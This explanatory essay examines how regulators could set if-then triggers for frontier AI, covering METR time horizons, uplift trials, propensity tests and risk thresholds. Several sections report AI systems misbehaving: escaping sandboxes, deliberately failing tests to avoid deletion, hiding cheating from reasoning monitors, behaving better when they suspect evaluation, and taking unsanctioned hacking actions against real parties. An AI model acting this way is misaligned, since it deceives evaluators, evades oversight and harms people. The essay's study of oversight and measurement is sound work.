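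An index of this kind covers only the abilities its benchmarks test. When Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in AI capabilities, it found one on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Those fields are natural targets for training because computers can check answers automatically, and Epoch warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much. The AI Futures Project would use something like the ECI to adjust its limits on compute, but with more weight on risky abilities such as AI research and with some private benchmarks. It expects companies to try to make their models underperform, so it proposes that auditors fine-tune the models on AI research tasks and have AI systems search each company's work for signs that it trained its models to underperform.

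METR's time horizon has the advantage of familiar units. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defined it as the time people typically take over tasks that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same ones. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A model with a one-hour horizon has even odds of completing a task that would take a person an hour, though the model itself may take more or less time.

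The first three estimates below come from METR (2026), which revised its tasks in January. The fourth comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | Range | Top of range divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 4.3 |
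| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 13.2 |

The last range is wide because METR can't find a model's limit without tasks the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest.

In November METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, a regulator who set a threshold at twice the current horizon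 would have less than four months before a model reached it.

How much this matters for harm is disputed. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50 percent is a low bar and that reliability has always been the main weakness of these systems. That is a good objection to forecasts about replacing engineers, but an attacker who can try many times may need much less than 50 percent. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues mainly that the tasks are artificial, since a computer can score them all, none requires dealing with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. METR concedes most of this. In its note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) points out that most months-long human work requires collaboration, while its tasks are self-contained.

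OpenAI's internal records suggest how large the difference is. In October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (iXBT, 2026). The task length at which they succeed half the time is therefore a few hours or less, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to hand over and may hand over harder ones as the agents improve. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such company data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. If so, a rule based on the time horizon would apply earlier than the danger warrants.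 A regulator might accept that as a safety margin, but its size would keep changing.

### Dangerous capabilities, propensity and safeguards

A test for one specific dangerous capability, such as Karnofsky's test involving a novice and a pathogen, is more closely tied to harm than any general index because it follows the steps that lead to the harm. Toh and Jain would give these tests the most weight in deciding who may use the most capable models. But evaluators can only test for dangers they have thought of. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve companies' safety policies and gave most of them close to zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

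A model's propensity to misbehave matters more the more it is used. If an agent takes a forbidden action once in 100,000 tasks, a laboratory that runs 1,000 tasks will probably never see it, while a company that runs a million tasks a day should expect about ten cases daily. Real research work also involves longer and more complicated interactions than tests do, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

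Safeguards need their own measurements. Stelling and colleagues borrow two terms from risk management: a key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the level of risk, and a key control indicator is a measurable proxy for how well the protections work. If the risk indicator reaches a set threshold, the control indicator must reach one too. In the pathogen example, the risk indicator might be the success rate of novices using the model, and the control indicator might be the share of expert attempts to extract dangerous advice that the filters stop. The developer then has to show, with a model of how the harm would occur, that meeting the control threshold keeps the remaining risk acceptable.

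Companies are weakest at the analysis that would justify such pairs. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that copied its peers' best practice on every point would still score only 39 percent for risk analysis and evaluation. For loss of control, companies typically describe open research directions instead of protections, so a control indicator would have little to measure.

A safeguard result also applies only to the setting where it was tested. Toh and Jain cite work in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model with public weights, for less than $200 of compute. A model that has strong filters while its developer hosts it can therefore have none once someone downloads it.

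### The oversight gap inside a company

Capability and propensity are properties of a model, but safeguards and many of the dangers of automated AI research depend on how a company runs the model. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics for tracking this automation and its effects. They care most about the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight a company's AI research needs and how much it gets. They define oversight as understanding the research and exercising informed control over it, for example by checking AI-written code for errors.

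A rule that measures only the model can miss risks that depend on how much of the model's work people can check. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes a day to a company's code, 2 percent of the changes have a serious defect, and staff can review 400 of them. If reviewers catch every defect they see, 12 defective changes a day get through. The company then switches to a model with half the error rate and twice the output. Staff still review 400 of its 2,000 daily changes, and 1 percent of the other 1,600 are defective, so 16 get through, even though an evaluator who tested the model alone would have recorded an improvement.

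Automation can also narrow the gap. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems leave detailed logs, that companies can monitor them continuously in a way no human employee would accept, and that automated reviewers may become better than people. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question, and several of the metrics are meant to answer it:

- the share of AI-produced work that has defects, at each level of human review
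- the time researchers spend on oversight
- the actions that AI systems may take without human approval
- the share of deliberate sabotage attempts that a company's monitoring catches in an experiment

Other metrics show how far automation has gone, including the number of researchers, how compute is divided between activities, and the share of research spending that goes to compute. A company can easily compile a list of permissions, but tracing defects back to their origin requires a new system for labelling work. Each metric can mislead when used alone. For example, the number of researchers might fall because of automation or because the company had a bad year. Chan and colleagues would worry more if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while defects were rising.

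OpenAI's figures show why reviewers' time is becoming scarce. According to iXBT's article, OpenAI's agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, up from 0.5, and more than two-thirds of researchers run at least four agents at once. The main ideas behind the company's recent models still come mostly from people. METR found something similar in November, when models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged none of them useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports.

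Staff surveys are easy to run but unreliable. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express reports, yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. The figures could both be right if compute or human judgement limits the rest of the work, but treating 12 as the increase in pace would greatly overstate it. METR has tried a stricter measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI system and human researchers achieve equal improvement. On a public contest to train a small language model faster, the horizons of six models ranged from $0 to $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Above a model's horizon, human researchers achieved more for the same money. Stronger models have since superseded Opus 4.8, the best of the six.

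Past incidents are the only trigger that doesn't require a forecast. Chan and colleagues propose tracking the number and severity of cases in which AI systems tried to subvert real research, for instance by sabotaging experiments or hiding misbehaviour. A rule could require a company to slow down after an event like the Hugging Face break-in. But a company with poor monitoring will report few incidents, and penalising it for the incidents it reports would give it a reason not to improve its monitoring. Counts also rise with use, so a regulator would need to know how many tasks the agents performed.

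### Levels and rates of change

Most if-then commitments depend on a level, such as what a model can do on the day of the test. A rule can instead measure a rate, such as how fast a company's models are improving. The two can give opposite answers when a company's models are weak but improving quickly, or dangerous but hardly changed in a year. Fist and Khan's fear of a Mythos-sized jump every week is about the rate. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed it, according to a statement quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

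Rates of improvement are harder to measure than levels of capability. A level threshold only requires that better models score higher, but a rate also requires each extra point to represent the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has this property. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a clear example of the problem in METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 are almost equally hard for AI, so increasing the length of tasks AI can complete from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

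Changing the test can also change the measured rate of progress. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although both estimates used mostly the same models. Different measures can also give different results for the same model. Marcus notes that Anthropic's Mythos looked like a leap on the time horizon but was close to the existing trend on the ECI.

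Which models the evaluator can see also matters. In August 2026 IFP, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, noted that Anthropic's benchmarks put Mythos on a new, higher trend while Epoch's independent ones showed no recent speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) then included unreleased models and estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi points out that the public models alone instead fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in the growth rate. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusion because, as METR discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

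### Doubts about measurement

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued on ChinaTalk's podcast in September 2026 that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred "pacing" to "pause". His claim about measurement is close to true for general capability, because the best models are inside companies, the scales have no fixed unit, and the error ranges are wide.

A rule does not always need a precise measurement, though. The range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. If a rule had set its threshold at 4 hours, the whole range would have been above it, and no better estimate would have been needed. If the threshold had been 24 hours, the test could not have shown whether the model was above it. Several other triggers do not require measuring the frontier. These include training compute, the actions that agents may take without approval, and a test of whether novices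 can produce a pathogen. Lambert's objection is strongest against rules that depend on the rate of general progress, which are the rules that people worried about automated AI research most want.

The opposite mistake would be to choose a trigger because it is easy to measure, even if something else describes the risk better. The AI Futures Project accepts that the pace of progress is an imperfect proxy for risk. Suppose a company catches its model trying to align the next model to itself. Slowing down would probably help, but the company should above all withdraw the model, and a limit on compute does not require that. A compute limit also does not reward a company for choosing a safer training method that uses ten times the compute. A rule based on a direct assessment of the risk could require the withdrawal and reward the safer method.

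Such an assessment is also easier to manipulate. Companies would press the assessors to find their systems safe, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. A compute limit, by contrast, affects all the frontier companies alike. Crude measures are therefore worth keeping for decisions that must be made early, such as which companies must admit evaluators and which training runs the evaluators must watch. Whether a particular model may go ahead should depend on tests of the specific dangers and of the safeguards against them.

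## How reliable tests of an individual model are

Treating two models differently requires testing them first. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure what a model can do, human uplift trials measure how much it helps people, and propensity tests measure how often it misbehaves. A worrying result from any of these is usually good evidence of a problem, but a reassuring result is harder to interpret, because an unsafe model can look safe if the testers made too little effort or if it recognised the test.

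### What a model can do

Evaluators start a dangerous-capability evaluation by working out how a harm would happen and which steps an attacker would need help with. They turn those steps into tasks they can score. They give the model tools and a token budget, switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse, and run each task several times. Finally, they compare the results with those of human experts or with a score fixed in advance.

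The Virology Capabilities Test, a widely used biology test, has 322 questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22 percent on parts of it, while the latest models scored 55 to 61 percent on their own. Biology novices using AI scored only 28 percent. A high score therefore shows that a model can answer such questions, but not that a novice could use it to get the right answers.

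Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a monitor to look for cheating in its evaluations but warns that the monitor may miss some attempts. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a cybersecurity test impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. If evaluators can exclude cheating, a success shows that the model has the ability, while a failure shows only that these testers did not bring it out with the tools and budget they had.

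### How much a model helps people

A human uplift trial is a practical version of Karnofsky's experiment with novices and a control group. One group can use only the internet, and the other can also use the model. The difference between their scores is an estimate of how much the model helped.

Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025, tested whether the model helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). People who used Opus 4 without its safeguards scored higher and made fewer serious errors, according to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026). But a real attempt would also take practical skill, materials and persistence.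 The groups were also so small that a few unusually able people could change the result.

The largest laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), found no significant benefit from AI assistance. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the best models of mid-2025. The researchers registered their plan in advance and did not know which participants had AI. In the AI group, 5.2 percent finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group.

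Those percentages represent four people and five people, too few to settle much. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to about 7 points better. The interval for the AI group's own success rate is about 2 to 13 percent, which includes the 10 percent that Karnofsky suggested as a threshold. The trial therefore could not have shown whether the models had crossed that threshold, even if its tasks had been a perfect stand-in for making a weapon. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, reports that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 measures. This suggests some benefit from AI, but the same people produced all 17 results, so they are not independent confirmations.

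*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later reanalysis, used chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to study one step that participants could plan entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen suitable materials. The reanalysis found that only 29 of them had used a combination and a method that could have worked, and that the models had often given bad advice. Since 12 people went on to succeed, the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41 percent rather than 21 percent. A lack of manual skill was therefore a smaller obstacle than it first seemed. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held the participants back.

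The benefit is already large on computer tasks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, across eight sets of biosecurity tasks. They beat experts on several of these sets, according to *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026). The computer and laboratory findings can both be right if the models of 2025 helped people much more with analysis than with laboratory work. A regulator who had read only one of the studies could have reached the wrong conclusion.

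These trials also take a long time. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026, after companies had released better models. Requiring a new trial for each model would add months to every release, much like a uniform delay. A rule could rely on the most recent trial instead, but that would mean assessing a new model by the mistakes an older one made.

### How often a model misbehaves

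For a propensity test, evaluators give the model an ordinary task in a realistic situation where it could break a rule. They run the test many times with varied details, and people or other AI systems read the records and count the violations. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models working in a simulated AI company, and also checked whether they could tell the simulation from real use.

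Anthropic tests whether its models will escape from a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach. It uses more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, and the model can complete most of the tasks only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

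| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The difference between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 is about four scenarios, which could easily be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the fall from 39 percent to 3.1 percent. These figures don't estimate how often the models would break out in ordinary work, where they can usually finish a task without doing so.

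Propensity tests are more useful for comparing models. When AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage, Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so about twice as often as Opus 4.6. Differences between companies can be much larger. The security company Gray Swan measured how often models cheat to get a better grade, and Fakti.bg's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати* reports rates from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But the GPT-6.2 result comes from only 25 scenarios, and a company could train its models to do well on those without changing much else.

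A perfect test record would not rule out rare misbehavior. If a model behaved well in 1,800 independent scenarios, testers could be 95 percent confident only that it misbehaves in fewer than about one in 600 similar cases. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing a rate below one in 100,000 with the same confidence would take about 300,000 trials without a violation.

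### Weak effort, easy tasks and deliberate failure

Capability tests often understate what a model can do because testers let it use too few tokens. In May 2026 AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task on its main set of cybersecurity tasks, although it used up to 100 million in experiments. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI considered the limit low and thought that recent models would gain most from a higher one. A criminal group or a government might use far more tokens than the testers did.

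Test results also depend on the number of attempts. In the same round of tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview broke through a simulated network called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. A model whose true success rate was one in ten would fail all ten attempts about 35 percent of the time, and the testers might conclude that it lacked the ability, even though an attacker could keep trying. A rule should therefore specify the budget, the tools and the number of attempts, so that a company can't get permission to proceed by testing less thoroughly.

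Tasks can also be too easy to show differences between models, or between people with AI and people without it. In 2024 Anthropic ran a small study of basic laboratory procedures and found no evidence that Claude helped. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that all the participants did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. A trial cannot detect much uplift if the control group has little room to improve.

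Cybersecurity tests can now be too easy to measure the full ability of the strongest models. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that was its hardest test yet. OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling". Such a result is still enough to apply a rule whose threshold is below the test's difficulty, but it can't show whether a model has passed a second threshold above that difficulty, or whether the next model is much more dangerous.

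A model may also fail a test on purpose. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the US think tank IAPS, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers but submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. Testers can't fix this with harder tasks, because the model's score no longer depends on its ability. Deliberate failure undermines the argument from inability, in which a developer treats a model's failures as the limit of what it can do.

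If a small number of models fail tests on purpose, that could change which policy is better. In the earlier example, 5 percent of models were dangerous, and the expected loss was 6.4 with a test that caught 90 percent of them, compared with 10 for delaying every model. If one dangerous model in five fails the capability test on purpose and passes as safe, the test catches only 72 percent of the dangerous models, the expected loss rises to 15.3, and delaying every model is the better policy. Nobody knows the real share, so a regulator would need some evidence about it before relying on low scores from models that can deceive their testers.

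### Evaluation awareness

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) puts the rate at 1 to 2 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 percent for experimental models. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception. IAPS reports that when AISI tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but revealed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. The previous model identified them 72 percent of the time and revealed this in 11 percent of interactions.

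In December 2026 AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a report on its pre-release tests. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cites the report's finding that in one alignment test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an evaluation. This does not mean that the model was sure it was being evaluated, or that it changed its behaviour in all those cases.

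Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to capturing how awareness of a test affects behaviour. Its investigators examine the model's internal workings and record whether this awareness is connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they found such a connection in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic does not report whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A regulator would need this information to correct the test results.

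A rough calculation shows how much it could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3.1 percent of test runs and suspects a test in 96 percent of them. Its rate of misbehaviour when it suspects nothing depends on how far suspicion restrains it:

| Reduction in misbehaviour when the model suspects a test | Rate when it does not |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1% |
| 50% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 22.8% |
| 99% | 62.5% |
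| 100% | 77.5% |

The 3.1 percent comes from Anthropic's sandbox and the 96 percent from AISI's test, so this is not an estimate for Mythos 5.2. The same test result could come from a model that rarely misbehaves or from one that misbehaves most of the time when it thinks nobody is checking.

Some evidence suggests that models restrain themselves when they suspect they are being tested. Hobbhahn reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. But awareness probably doesn't explain all of the improvement in Anthropic's sandbox results. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 had nearly the same awareness score in the audits, yet Mythos 5.1 broke out of the sandbox about six times as often. The audits and the sandbox are different tests, so this is only weak evidence that training made a real difference.

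Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

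Newer models behaved better in the recreated exercise, and the two organisations disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the rival explanations as improved training and awareness of being evaluated. A conditional rule would have to distinguish between them, because better behaviour justifies letting development proceed if training made the model safer, but the regulator learns little from it if the model merely recognised the test.

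### When developers train against the measure

A test can stop working when a developer trains a model directly to improve what the test measures. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI showed this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but hid its intention.

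A count of only the cheating that the model wrote about would have shown an improvement, even though the model had mostly become harder to read. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend that developers avoid strong training pressure on written reasoning. A conditional rule could create that pressure. If permission to proceed depended on how rarely a model wrote about breaking rules, the easiest way to qualify would be to train it not to write about doing so. Regulators could forbid developers from training on such a measure, or keep some tests secret and use them only for the final decision.

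The people who interpret the tests are under pressure too, because judging a model dangerous may mean halting their own company's development. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its safety policy, wrote a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, about the policy's 2026 revision. He says the company's risk assessment felt subject to "distortive pressures" as it prepared for the next level of protections. He saw no way to reach that level in time without pausing development, possibly for years.

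### The grey zone

Karnofsky's essay also describes a case in which evidence about a model remained inconclusive. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated the third of its AI Safety Levels, ASL-3, for the first time. Anthropic's policy, which had rested on if-then commitments since 2023, defined these levels and the protections each requires. ASL-3 includes filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as stronger security against theft of the model's weights.

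Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Opus 4 lists evidence including the planning trial, long virology tasks and attempts by experts to get dangerous help. The results did not show that the model would enable an attack. Anthropic called the activation precautionary because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomised trial whose results were "forthcoming".

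Karnofsky calls this situation a "grey zone". A company enters it when it can no longer make a good case that the risk is low, and leaves it only when it can convince most people that the risk is high. He once expected a single threshold, which models would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough that the evidence would persuade governments to act. He now thinks the gap between these two points is potentially vast and that AI companies will spend a long time in it.

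A rule's response in the grey zone should depend on how much of a burden it imposes. The ASL-3 filters affected a narrow range of requests, so Anthropic could accept them without proof of danger. A pause of several years would be a far greater burden, and Karnofsky argues that a company that paused alone on such evidence would mostly appear to be raising a false alarm. This is a reasonable argument against pausing alone, but it also suits a company that wants to continue. A developer that may continue until the danger is obvious gains little by finding evidence that would make it obvious.

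The next biological threshold is similarly uncertain. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams of experts use the model on difficult projects. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees with the decision but complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would have changed it. Without a stated number, each improvement can seem too small to matter.

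### Making the tests more reliable

More effort would fix some of these errors. Evaluators can pay for more attempts and larger token budgets, train a model briefly on the task, or study its internal workings. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers need enough access to detect when a model suspects it is being tested but does not say so, and to change its internal state during a test. They could then compare its behaviour with and without the suspicion and estimate how much the suspicion restrains it. But this only works if the method removes the suspicion, and testers can't confirm that by asking the model.

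Testing can also continue after release. In December 2026 OpenAI described combining fixed tests, monitoring of models in use, and audits in which AI agents search for failures. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) notes that each method has limits, for example that fixed tests cover only known risks and that the audits cannot show how common a failure is. OpenAI also found that models which reasoned more about how they were being graded heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar tests, so tests can understate how safely a model behaves. Monitoring would reveal whether a model behaves better or worse in use than in tests, but only once people are already using it.

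Outside testers have less reason to want a favourable result. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR also found significant problems with the rigour of the analysis, though it did not show that the risk was high. Outside testers still face the technical problems, and AISI acknowledges that its own alignment tests cover only a limited number of scenarios.

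Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, suggests measuring how good a model is at the skills it would need to deceive testers, such as recognizing when it is being tested and controlling what it writes in its reasoning. A clean test result means more if the model is poor at these skills, but if it is good at them, even a long series of clean results would be weak evidence.

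A safety margin, such as Karnofsky's buffer, can make up for errors whose size people roughly know, such as a token budget that was too small. It helps much less against deception, where the true rate might be 3 percent or 77 percent. There is also no agreed way to turn test results into a probability of harm. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain that nuclear engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail and estimate the chance of each, whereas general-purpose AI works in open-ended settings where nobody can make such a list.

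For now, a rule should treat good and bad results differently. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think the situation is simulated. A single confirmed failure of this kind can justify holding a model back. A clean result should count in a model's favour only if the tasks were hard enough, the testers made a serious effort, and they have some evidence of how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

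## Setting the threshold

When Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its next biological threshold, outsiders could not tell what score would have led to the opposite decision. To state such a score in advance, someone has to make a political choice about how much risk is tolerable, then work out which test result would mean that a model exceeds that level. The second step requires a risk model that describes how the harm would occur, and the evidence for such risk models is still weak.

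### From tolerable harm to a test score

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, the chance that criminals use a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. A capability threshold describes what a model can do. They would derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds by stating the tolerable risk, mapping the steps from a model's abilities to the harm, and finding the level of ability at which the estimated risk becomes too high. Evaluators can then test for that level of ability.

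*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives the most detailed worked example, which considers lone attackers who try to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. The model multiplies the number of people with a given education by the share who could make the virus, the share who would get past other obstacles, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack causes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. Righetti then asks what would change if a randomised trial found that AI enabled 10 percent more science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and if experts also judged AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory.

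| | Without such AI | With such AI and no new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates able to make the virus | about 1% | about 11% |
| Chance of an epidemic, per year | 0.15% (range 0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (about 1,000 to 305,000) |

Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths a year at about $100 billion, a level of harm that OpenAI counts as severe in its safety policy. A regulator who wanted to keep harm below that level could therefore set the capability threshold at a 10-point rise in the trial, combined with satisfactory attack plans.

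Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median for the second scenario was 8,000 deaths a year, or 6,000 more than without AI. At Righetti's implied value of roughly $8 million per death, the additional deaths come to about $50 billion, so the same trial result would reach the $100 billion mark by his estimate but not by theirs.

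Even so, a numerical threshold makes evidence easier to use. The laboratory trial with models from mid-2025 was too small to settle much, but the upper end of its confidence interval for the benefit of AI was about 7 percentage points. It would therefore have been some evidence, though not very strong, that those models were below a threshold of 10 points. The participants and tasks were not exactly the ones Righetti had in mind, and newer models may help more.

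*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to look for minimum thresholds that all companies could share. It concludes that the evidence on biological weapons is too thin to support any number. It considers cyberattacks more tractable, and estimates their yearly harm by multiplying the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success. An attack usually has several steps that must all succeed, so modest improvements at each step compound. If an attack has five steps and each works half the time, about 3 percent of attempts succeed. If AI raises the success rate of each step to 70 percent, about 17 percent of attempts succeed.

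Their estimate also depends on how a company releases the model. Published weights allow more misuse than access for selected customers, so the same model could be under the threshold with restricted access and over it once anyone can download it. But the multipliers they use for this are assumptions, and their baseline for the yearly cost of cybercrime is about $500 billion, with a 90 percent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Nobody could detect an extra $1 billion, the amount of damage that recent state laws use to define a catastrophe, in annual totals this uncertain. A regulator would have to rely on the estimate's assumptions about each step.

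### Tripwires and risk tiers

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, takes a less numerical route. A tripwire is an ability that would call for strong and possibly costly protections. Karnofsky looked for abilities with a nontrivial likelihood of causing a catastrophe worth more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of causing one worth more than $10 billion, and did not put probabilities on those words. He arrived at six candidates:

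- advising a novice on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon
- helping a moderately resourced state develop far more damaging weapons of this kind
- raising such a state's hacking ability to the level of the top intelligence services
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws
- making professional persuasion much more cost-effective
- automating AI research, or greatly speeding it up

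He thought the case for very high damage was probably weaker for the two cyber tripwires than for some of the others. He also disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

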